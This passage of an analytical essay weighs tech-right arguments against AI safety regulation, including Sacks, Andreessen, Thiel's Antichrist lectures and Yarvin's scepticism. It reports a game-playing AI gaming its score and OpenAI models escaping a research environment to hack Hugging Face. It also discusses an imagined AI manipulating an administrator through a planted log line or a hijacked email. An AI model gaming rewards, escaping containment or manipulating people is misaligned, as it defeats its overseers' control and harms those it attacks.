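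Amodei has the stronger argument here. To use regulation against its rivals, a company needs rules that cost those rivals more than itself, and SB 53 costs small rivals nothing. The big companies also didn't behave like a cartel. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI tried to pressure the bill's supporters with legal threats.

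The charge has more force against Anthropic's later proposals. In June 2026 the company suggested giving the government standing authority to block advanced models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Amodei defended the company's approach on X that August, after the investor Gavin Baker had criticised it on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it. That seems right, but it means that SB 53's exemption is not evidence of how a much stronger law would work. In the ensuing argument Sacks, who had by then left his post as czar, called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI",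 referring to the offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval. A wait of several months would hurt a new company with a single product more than an established one with several already on sale.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, addressed whether the companies' leaders believe their own warnings by arguing that they had given the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei had a 62-page debate about strategy with Yudkowsky and others who worried about superintelligence. He had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley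 recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, supports this account. He wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He also wrote, in posts that appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), that executives tend to soften their fears when they talk to the press.

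It is very unlikely, then, that Amodei invented his fears to capture a market that didn't yet exist. This is a good answer to Sacks, who alleged a strategy, but not to Andreessen, whose model allows for sincere people whose rules end up enriching someone, possibly themselves. Andreessen's model also applies to him and Sacks, who invest in technology companies and may be both sincere and self-interested when they oppose the rules.

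Sacks thinks that warnings of extinction bring regulation and that Anthropic wants it. Some critics with no link to the tech right think the warnings help the industry avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argued that AI companies emphasise future dangers to escape regulation of their current products. Since critics can find a commercial motive whether the warnings lead to more regulation or less, guesses about motive deserve little weight.

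### Government control

Andreessen also believes that AI rules would give the state dangerous powers, based on what happened to social media. He says governments and activists first demanded the removal of material that nearly everyone objected to, then of more and more, a slippery slope he calls "an inevitability". He thinks AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so the people who decide what it may say will have much more power than any social media censor. He concludes that rules on AI's output would lead to a dictatorship over speech, like the one in George Orwell's *1984*.

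Sacks worries more about this danger than about extinction. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises the Republican version of the argument, in which laws against "algorithmic discrimination" in Democratic states force companies to build progressive opinions into their models. In August 2026 Sacks wrote that Amodei considers advanced AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

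A government that controlled what AI models told people could use them for censorship, so the fear has some basis. But it lumps together laws with different purposes. Laws against algorithmic discrimination concern how automated systems treat people, such as job or loan applicants. SB 1047 and SB 53 contained no rules about a model's political opinions. Andreessen could reply that officials with the power to block a dangerous model might one day block one whose politics they disliked. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's 2026 proposal, and a good reason to define narrowly what the tests may cover. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to publish safety procedures. Governments also don't need the AI safety movement to give them the idea of restricting models. Kahn mentions that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

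Andreessen also argues that no free society would survive the measures needed to stop AI from spreading. Plutonium is hard to get, but anyone can learn to build AI, because it consists of mathematics and code. Stopping its spread, he wrote, would take something like "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers".

AI safety advocates usually answer that the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which a government can find and inspect without looking at anyone's laptop. Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued about whether this would work. One feared that her husband would never again be able to buy a useful home computer, and another said AI chips are only improved versions of things billions of people already own. A third replied that the government could restrict the improved version and leave the ordinary one alone.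 That commenter expected people to push against the limit but thought a wide safety margin would deal with it.

The margin would probably shrink as chips and training methods improve. A model that once took a whole data centre may need much less equipment, so a government enforcing a ban would have to monitor more and more computers over time. Andreessen's objection is therefore serious for anyone who wants a long-lasting ban, as Yudkowsky does. It has little to do with SB 1047, which applied only to models that were very expensive to train.

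Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would rely on existing laws, since every bad use he has heard of is already a crime, and would use AI to defend against cyberattacks and biological weapons. More work on defence is sensible, and many AI safety researchers want it too. But prosecution comes after the crime, which is too late if someone has started a pandemic. And when an AI system does harm that nobody intended, there may be no criminal to prosecute.

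### The race with China

Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He argued that the leading country will spread its vision of AI around the world, that China's government wants AI for controlling its population, and that America would give China the lead by slowing down. He therefore wanted Americans to drive AI into their economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", and compared this to Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union.

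In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race, as Fortune (2026) reported. In July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well, he wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" and that it could win AI too. In August he argued that a regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

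Alexander has tried to estimate the size of the handicap. Strange Loop Canon's critical response, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarizes him as putting America's advantage in computing power at about ten times and the cost of safety rules at no more than 1 or 2 per cent of the cost of training. If computing power were all that mattered, even the higher figure would reduce a tenfold lead only to about 9.8. Chip exports matter far more, since a change in export policy could cut the American advantage from 30 times to 1.7 times. Alexander finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China and then support selling chips to China. Amodei made a similar point in his answer to Sacks, and said Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control.

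Those figures are reassuring about a law like SB 53, which mostly requires companies to write things down and publish them. They are less reassuring about a government power to block releases, because its main drawback would be delay. If a Chinese company is only a few months behind, waiting a few months for approval could matter a lot. Kahn objects that China already regulates AI more strictly than America in some ways, such as by requiring labels on AI-generated content, but a labeling requirement doesn't delay a model's release for months.

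The more serious problem is that the argument assumes the winner of the race can control what it builds, which AI safety researchers doubt. If nobody can control such a system, it matters much less which country builds it first, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it. The China argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already think the danger is small. People who think it is large could accept all its claims about the Chinese government and still conclude that America should restrict chip exports and seek an agreement with Beijing.

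### Untestable forecasts and the cost of delay

Andreessen has two direct reasons for rejecting the idea that AI could kill everyone. He calls it "a profound category error" because evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, but AI did not evolve and so, he argues, has no goals of its own. He also calls the idea unscientific. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asks. "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that the danger was close. He thinks believers have little to offer except that nobody can prove it won't happen.

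Clark's speech contains a good reply to the point about goals, though he didn't address it to Andreessen. In December 2016 he and Amodei published a recording of a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program kept circling back to hit a high-scoring barrel, bouncing off walls and catching fire on the way, and it would have done so for ever. The program wasn't alive and had no evolved instincts, but it still pursued something its makers didn't want, because they had rewarded the score when they wanted a finished race. Clark thinks that training a chatbot to be helpful raises the same problem. He also said that his policy ideas don't depend on whether AI is conscious.

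A burning boat in a video game is far less serious than human extinction. A more worrying case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. The incident contradicts Andreessen's claim that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", because OpenAI temporarily lost control of models it owned.

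Such cases also answer part of his question about testing. People who expect a catastrophe believe that training can produce goals nobody chose and that capable systems will escape confinement. Researchers can look for both, and have found examples of both. They can't test the last step, from these failures to extinction, because no one would survive to observe the result. Some uncertainty is unavoidable, including for optimists such as Andreessen, whose forecast that AI could lead to a "material utopia" is no easier to test in advance.

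His question about how anyone would know that danger was close is the hardest to answer. AI safety advocates have no agreed threshold, and SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations roughly measured a model's power, but not whether it was dangerous. But people who complain about missing evidence should welcome Clark's request that companies publish more of it.

In August 2025, Sacks wrote that the doomers had wrongly predicted that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave all its rivals behind, when in fact the leading companies' models had stayed close together (covered in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). This fits badly with Andreessen's complaint that the doomers' forecast can't be tested, since an untestable forecast can't be shown to be wrong. Sacks's argument is better than Andreessen's, though, because it points to something that happened.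 But it only counts against a sudden takeover by a single system. Several companies with equally good models could still each lose control of them.

By September 2026, some experts thought the danger was very close. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). That month, Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

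Alexander's main evidence that the worry extends beyond the AI companies is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. He describes them as mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. He adds that Hinton and Bengio have both turned to warning the public. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning with Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company and isn't worried.

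The survey came from AI Impacts, a research group that has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and critics have disputed its methods for years. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is about the previous round, in 2023, when 2,778 researchers responded, only about 15 per cent of those invited. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI hadn't bothered to answer.

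Grace and her co-authors also found that the answers varied with the wording of the question. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reports that the survey's answers to one version had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. So half the respondents to that question put the risk at 5 per cent or less, and a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean.

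The percentages are opinions, and AI researchers have no record of successfully predicting catastrophes. Alexander also overstates his case when he writes that independent experts are "just as concerned" as company employees, because the totals he cites don't compare the two. But Andreessen had called fear of AI a cult with a few industry experts in it, and the surveys are strong evidence against that description. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

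Andreessen claims in his manifesto that slowing AI is "a form of murder", but he doesn't compare the deaths AI could have prevented during a delay with the lives the delay might save by making a catastrophe less likely. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. If the delay also lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, it would save the same number of lives on average, counting only people alive now, because 0.75 per cent of 8 billion is 60 million.

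On these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI would prevent only some of the deaths, a smaller cut is enough. Andreessen thinks the risk is zero, so for him no delay could be worthwhile. For someone who thinks it is 10 per cent, the delay has to remove only about a thirteenth of the risk. It is uncertain whether a delay would do that, since a pause in which researchers learned nothing might save nobody. The deaths caused by delay are a real objection, but deciding whether to delay also requires an estimate of the danger.

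### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich effective altruists, who he wrote had spent "propaganda money" to frighten the public (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He said that donors had put more than $1 billion into the cause, and that only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 83 per cent of people in China. He concluded that the money had produced the difference. In September 2026 the administration made effective altruism a target of its own.

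Sacks took the funding figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches how the media cover technology. She has mapped hundreds of groups that work on the risk of extinction from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors. The donors include Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

Much of this is true. A few donors provide much of the money, and some of it pays for persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on safety groups that pay online creators to spread their message. Open Philanthropy was the first backer of a fellowship that places AI staff in congressional offices, though the fellowship's director says it doesn't select people for their views on long-term risks. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so some people who pay for warnings about AI have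 owned part of a company that asks for regulation.

The $1 billion figure is less useful than it looks because it includes a large gift to one charity, which isn't the same as money already spent on changing people's minds about AI. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's "AI panic", Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on the field since 2014. Another summary put the total at $883 million. She later explained on X, in a post preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, that both figures left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gave her totals of about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. That $665 million was a cryptocurrency gift that Buterin made to the institute in 2021.

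The total also covers research. AlgorithmWatch (2025) put Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety research at $336 million, and some of that money pays for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Even if all of the $1 billion had gone on publicity, it would come to around $100 million a year over a decade. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, compares the field with efforts to limit climate change, which received $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023. Clark said the leading AI companies spent tens of billions on training infrastructure in 2025.

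Opponents have since published much bigger numbers. According to a New York Post article excerpted on bubbles.town, a group called the Bull Moose Project says a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion. That total very probably includes money unrelated to AI, since Coefficient Giving also makes large grants for global health and farm animal welfare.

The comparison with China doesn't show that the money worked. Ipsos, the polling company behind those figures, found that 40 per cent of Canadians and 36 per cent of Dutch people thought AI did more good than harm. Americans were about as wary as people in other rich countries where effective altruists have spent much less. China also has a censored press and a recent history of very fast growth, unlike America. Amodei's explanation is "a crisis of trust", in which AI companies promised great benefits, such as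 cures for cancer, and haven't yet delivered them.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not what the billionaires talk about. He may be right about what comes to mind first, but fear of extinction is also common. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Safety groups have worked hard to spread this belief and may well have had some success, although films about murderous robots began spreading it long before they did.

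Even if the donors had created all of the fear, it could still be justified. Rich people have paid for campaigns against smoking, and smoking does cause cancer. Adelstein likewise argued that the fact that some wealthy people take AI risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". But funding does matter to readers who can't judge the technical arguments and must rely on experts, because an expert whose salary depends on the danger being taken seriously deserves less trust. These readers should look for experts with nothing to gain, and give less weight to surveys from a group that the same donors have supported.

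Donors' incentives have also begun to change. TNW reported in September 2026 that much of the new funding for AI safety comes from AI companies or from the shares of their founders and employees. Those donors grow richer when the public trusts AI, so they have less reason to frighten people than Sacks supposed and more reason to be lenient with the companies.

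## Why does Peter Thiel, who once funded AI safety, now condemn it?

Peter Thiel funded AI safety long before most of the donors Sacks complains about. He first gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in 2005, about five years before Tallinn did and more than a decade before Moskovitz's foundation did. In the autumn of 2025, he told an audience in San Francisco that Yudkowsky was one of the "legionnaires of the Antichrist". The phrase comes from his argument, part economic and part theological, that people who ask for worldwide controls on AI are helping to bring about a world dictatorship.

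### What Thiel paid for

Yudkowsky's institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Thiel's support from December 2005, when he offered to match donations up to $100,000. Donors claimed the full amount by February, and that month he joined the institute's board of advisers. In May 2007 he backed another matching offer, for $400,000, to fund research on "safe, stable self-improving systems", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007).

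In December 2010, Thiel invited wealthy people to an evening he called "Breakthrough Philanthropy". His foundation would match each guest's gifts to eight unusual charities, up to $1,000 per charity. The eight included the Singularity Institute and the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build floating cities. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimated that about 200 people came, so the offer could have cost Thiel as much as $1.6 million.

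MIRI's donor list, *Top Contributors*, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in total. That was a lot of money for a small organisation in the 2000s, though only about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy later gave. It was more than four times what any other donor on the list of past supporters gave.

Thiel also helped Yudkowsky meet people. Thiel, the institute and the futurist Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, according to *The Optimist*, a book about Sam Altman excerpted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. At the afterparty of the August 2010 summit in San Francisco, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind. The introduction helped DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, find its first big investor. Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

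This was less odd in 2010 than it looks now, because the institute itself hoped to build a superintelligence. In its tax filings from 2000 to 2006, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A biography of Thiel from SMU, a Dallas university where he spoke, mentions that he "funds the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute". Thiel seems to have thought of the institute as an ambitious technology project with sensible precautions, much like the others he supported.

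Thiel explained the break in a talk in late 2022. He recalled noticing around 2015 that the people at the institute no longer seemed to be working very hard on AI and had become gloomy about where it would lead. In his view, they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites in 15 years. An essay that Yudkowsky posted on April Fools' Day 2022 confirmed this for him. Yudkowsky wrote, apparently in earnest, that humanity was unlikely to survive AI and should try to die with dignity.

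The dates fit, since Timelines has Thiel's funding ending in 2015. His description is about half right. The institute did stop trying to build an AI, and its staff did grow more pessimistic. But they grew pessimistic because they had spent years trying to make a superintelligence safe without success, not because they had turned against technology in general. Yudkowsky was already asking how to make such a machine benevolent in 2001, so he had this worry when Thiel began funding him.

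By February 2024 Thiel objected to rationalism as a whole. He explained why to the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler (2024), where he also discussed the danger of a totalitarian world state, which he thought other people overlooked.

### From stagnation to the Antichrist

Thiel has set out his argument in pieces over about two years. He gave a long interview to the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, in October 2024, and another to Ross Douthat of The New York Times in June 2025. That September and October he gave four private lectures in San Francisco, which somebody recorded and leaked. He repeated the series in Rome in March 2026. He has also written two essays with his friend Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious magazine.

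The economic part of Thiel's argument came first. He has said for years that technology has advanced slowly since about 1970, except in computing. Travel, one of his examples, got faster for centuries with ships, railways and aircraft, until Concorde retired in 2003 and nothing replaced it.

Thiel thinks stagnation is politically dangerous, for reasons he takes from René Girard, a Christian thinker who was his mentor at Stanford. Girard believed that people mostly want things because other people want them, so they become rivals even when nobody is poor. In Girard's account, ancient societies ended the fighting by blaming one victim, a scapegoat, and killing or expelling him. Economic growth is a better way to keep the peace, because each rival can have more. Without growth, one person's gain is another's loss, and Thiel expects the result to be a "zero sum nasty Malthusian society" that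 becomes increasingly autocratic.

AI matters to Thiel because he sees it as nearly the only technology still advancing. "If you don't have A.I., wow, there's just nothing going on," he told Douthat. But he rated its importance as "more than a nothing burger" and less than a total transformation of society, roughly on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, and he wasn't sure it would be enough to end the stagnation. He also expected governments to regulate or outlaw it, as he thinks they have done with other inventions.

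The theological part is about how a government could become powerful enough to do that everywhere. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a tyrant who rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that Nero and perhaps Napoleon were early examples, and he has said that the Antichrist could also be an ideology or a system. In his lectures he asked how one person could take over the planet in a lifetime. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes the answer he had already given Douthat: "you talk about Armageddon nonstop". Frightened people would hand over power to whoever promised to protect them. Paul warns in one of his letters of people who say "peace and safety", and Thiel treats the phrase as the Antichrist's slogan.

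Thiel and Wolfe present the historical evidence in *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things in November 2025. They begin with *New Atlantis*, Francis Bacon's 1626 story about an island whose scientists can do almost anything, and argue that the atomic bomb ended this confidence in science. In 1946 the film *One World or None* presented Americans with a choice between international control of atomic energy and death, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer agreed that lasting peace needed a world government. The essay then turns to *Watchmen*, a 1980s comic in which a billionaire kills millions of New Yorkers with a fake alien, and the Americans and Soviets unite against the supposed invaders. Thiel and Wolfe write that the billionaire understands that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future".

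Thiel thinks some of the machinery for such a government already exists. He told Douthat that other countries defer to the American agencies that approve drugs and nuclear reactors, so nobody can design a small reactor and just build it in Argentina. In the lectures he also cited tax treaties, financial sanctions and the SWIFT system for bank payments, which make it "quite difficult to hide one's money". In his view, a global AI regulator would restrict AI the way the American agencies restricted nuclear power.

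In the opening lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the 17th or 18th century. He said it is now "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples, according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which cites the recordings. In the second lecture he added Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, and called all three the Antichrist's legionnaires. He complained that they "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes him to mean that they serve the Antichrist without knowing it.

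Thiel has been more careful in print. Neither essay names an AI safety researcher. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in 2026, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict believed the end was near and was suspicious of a fellow theologian, Hans Küng, who wanted the world's religions to agree on a shared ethic for the sake of peace. They mention AI once, in a list of dangers that young people "understand and fear". The headline of Lichtenberg's Fortune article calls the essay's Antichrist "a tech and climate regulator", but that description fits the lectures much better. Thiel made his harshest remarks about AI safety in talks he meant to keep private, although several news organisations have confirmed that the transcripts are genuine.

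Thiel's own recommendation is vague. In the first essay, a Christian asked to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon answers "Neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies". In the lectures, Thiel declined to give a formula and told his audience to think for themselves. He thinks America is the country most likely to hold off a world state and also the most likely to become one.

### How much depends on AI being weak?

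Unlike Andreessen, Thiel acknowledges the danger of AI. He told the Hoover Institution (2024) that nuclear weapons and AI have apocalyptic potential and that people should take it seriously. But he thinks a society without growth would be even more dangerous. His case therefore depends on comparing two risks, and he has never said how large he thinks either one is.

Thiel's argument then depends on how powerful AI will be, and it has a problem whether his estimate is right or too low. If AI is about as important as the internet was, as he thinks, it may bring a similar boom. American productivity grew unusually fast for about ten years from the mid-1990s and then slowed again. Another boom like that would be welcome, but it would only postpone the stagnation he fears, and losing part of it to regulation would hardly decide whether the world ends in tyranny. If AI is instead powerful enough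 to end stagnation for good, it would do much of the thinking and inventing that people do today, and a system that can do that is far more likely to be one that people can lose control of.

Thiel could reply that a modest benefit is worth defending if there is nothing else to defend. That is a reasonable argument for opposing a bad AI law, but it doesn't show that the people who want the law are more dangerous than the technology.

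Thiel's argument also works without the theology. Governments have often taken extraordinary powers by promising to protect people from a threat, and some of those threats were exaggerated or invented, like the alien in *Watchmen*. Anyone who asks for such powers ought to face hard questions. But a person warning of a real catastrophe would also talk about it nonstop and ask governments to act together, so Thiel's test can't distinguish real threats from exaggerated or invented ones. That still requires looking at the evidence about AI. If the danger is small, he is right to be suspicious. He gave his low estimate of AI in June 2025. A year later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which has made that estimate harder to defend.

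### Do Yudkowsky and Bostrom want a world government?

Thiel overstates what they are asking for. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology, not all of science. Gizmodo quotes a recent article in The Atlantic in which Yudkowsky proposed to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty". A treaty is much less than a world government, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has not led to one since it took effect in 1970.

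Still, Yudkowsky would have governments enforce the treaty with bombs if necessary, and it would have to last until somebody worked out how to build a superintelligence safely, which might take decades. A dictator would be tempted to seize an institution that held that much power for that long, so supporters of the treaty should explain how they would limit that power.

Thiel has a stronger case against Bostrom. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom argued that if some invention made it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation, the world might need very intrusive policing and effective global governance. But he presented this as a conditional argument and discussed the risk that such powers would lead to tyranny. He had also included Thiel's great fear, a misguided world government that stops technological progress, in an early paper on existential risks. That paper appeared in 2002, three years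 before Thiel's first gift to the institute.

Yudkowsky dryly told The Washington Post that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*. His reply concerned doctrine and did not address the argument about stagnation.

### Tyranny with AI's help

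Thiel pays much more attention to tyrants who might restrict AI than to tyrants who might use it. Mulgrave (2026), in *Peter Thiel's katechon theology*, sums up Thiel's position as the belief that technological advancement is the enemy of tyranny. That is true of some technology, but AI could help a tyrant. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides, and AI systems could take over many of their jobs. AI could also read everyone's messages, which no secret police ever had the staff to do.

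Thiel has acknowledged some risk of AI tyranny. When the interviewer Peter Robinson asked him about China, he agreed that AI could strengthen the government's control and mentioned face recognition that follows people everywhere, but he called the talk about AI "somewhat exaggerated". He has also said that a future in which a few companies' language models mattered more than anything else would be "uncomfortably centralizing", but he doubted that it would happen. His calm about AI tyranny therefore depends on the same low estimate of AI as the rest of his argument.

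Thiel's essay on Bacon, written with Wolfe, offers grounds for a good argument against his condemnation of AI safety. They identify the Antichrist in *New Atlantis* as the man who secretly runs the island's scientific college, and they expect him to conquer the world with the college's submarines and aircraft. They find it hard to imagine any country conquering a planet that is mostly ocean without such inventions. If a world empire needs advanced technology, slowing the most powerful technology might delay the empire.

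Douthat put a version of this to Thiel in person. He suggested that the Antichrist could use the surveillance technology of Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, which works for the American military and police. Thiel partly concedes the point in the leaked lectures, where he says that PayPal and Palantir began as alternatives to state power and "get partially co-opted". If governments could co-opt those companies, they could presumably co-opt an AI company too.

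### What theologians say

The phrase "peace and safety" comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where he writes that sudden destruction will come upon people while they are saying it. The verse doesn't mention the Antichrist, and commentators usually take the speakers to be people who see no danger coming. On that reading, it fits Andreessen, who compares AI to a toaster, better than it fits Yudkowsky, who has been predicting sudden destruction for two decades.

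Thiel also relies on the idea of the *katechon*, a Greek word for whatever is holding the Antichrist back. The word appears in Paul's second letter to the same church, but Paul never explains what this force is, as a theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out. Readers can therefore see in it whatever they already favour. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party, saw it in strong states and empires. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026), Thiel learned about Schmitt's ideas decades ago from the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver.

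Palaver now rejects what Thiel has done with them. *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025) traces the idea of a political restrainer to archaic, pre-Christian religion. Palaver thinks Girard saw great danger in a new union of church and state, and believed sincere Christian practice could restrain evil well enough. Thiel might accept some of this. He told his San Francisco audience that a union of religious and imperial power was another form the Antichrist could take. He also hoped Vance, whose Senate campaign he had funded, would quarrel with the Pope more often.

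The lectures in Rome drew a sharper response. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, wrote an essay titled "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?" (The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* links to a translation). Chua-Eoan's *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (2026) noted that church bodies, including the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas, distanced themselves from Thiel. Pope Leo XIV, who supports rules for AI, did too. After the second essay came out, the Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) accused Thiel of misunderstanding Benedict as well.

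The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro made the objection that matters most for AI policy. Yuin Labs quotes him as saying that, on Thiel's view, any attempt to regulate AI becomes "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist". Lichtenberg also complains that the theory leaves no room for debate. If critics say a safety law costs too much or covers the wrong companies, legislators can amend it, but no amendment would satisfy critics who think the law's supporters are working for the Antichrist.

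Girard would probably have disliked this too. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* describes his work as an effort to undo the religious excuses people make for violence, and calls it strange that a student of his would use it to justify control by force. Girard's best-known warning was that people in a troubled society will demonize someone who didn't cause the trouble. Thiel believes his society has been stagnating since about 1970, before Yudkowsky (born in 1979) or Thunberg (born in 2003) was alive.

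## Does the hostility come from neoreactionary ideas, business interests or party politics?

Thiel's reasons for condemning AI safety are largely his own, so they can't explain why so many others on the tech right share his conclusion. Some critics blame the ideas of Yarvin and Land. If they are right, the people closest to the two writers should be the most hostile to AI safety and should borrow their arguments. Other critics think investors are protecting their money. In that case, hostility should depend on what people own, and investors should help politicians of either party who vote for their interests. The hostility may also be ordinary partisanship, with Republicans disliking AI safety because it looks like a Democratic cause. If so, it should divide people by party and should have started when Democrats took up the subject.

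The hostility can have more than one of these sources. Business interests best explain Andreessen's and Sacks's hostility, and partisanship helps explain how it spread to people who own no part of an AI company. Neoreactionary ideas explain rather little, mainly because the two men who founded neoreaction disagree with each other about AI, and most of the tech right disagrees with both.

### What Yarvin and Land think about AI

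Yarvin thinks AI risk is nothing to worry about. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, an essay published around 2022 in his newsletter, Gray Mirror, he argued that extra intelligence helps less and less, and that the smartest people alive are already near the point where more adds little. He wrote that a machine of unlimited intelligence would be more useful than they are, but wouldn't have the "quasi-magical" powers that he thinks Yudkowsky imagines. He advised people who study AI risk to pocket their grants and go to the beach.

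Yarvin argued that however clever an AI is, its power to work through people is limited by what they will understand and believe. He mocked a scenario in which an AI persuades a system administrator to help it take over the world by planting a line of text in a server's log. A real administrator, he argued, ignores anything that seems weird to him and gives a line in a log much less weight than an email from his boss. Yarvin acknowledged that the AI might break into the boss's email account but dismissed this as something out of a graphic novel, even though ordinary fraudsters do it all the time.

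The other limit Yarvin described is ignorance, since an AI can't tell by thinking which servers have a flaw that would let it in. He borrowed an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which people try to work out the length of the Emperor of China's nose without ever having seen it. A brilliant AI could make a good guess from DNA and portraits of the Emperor's relatives, but his doctor could measure it more accurately with calipers. Yarvin added that if anyone could take over servers across the internet with a simple request for a web page, somebody would already be trying it.

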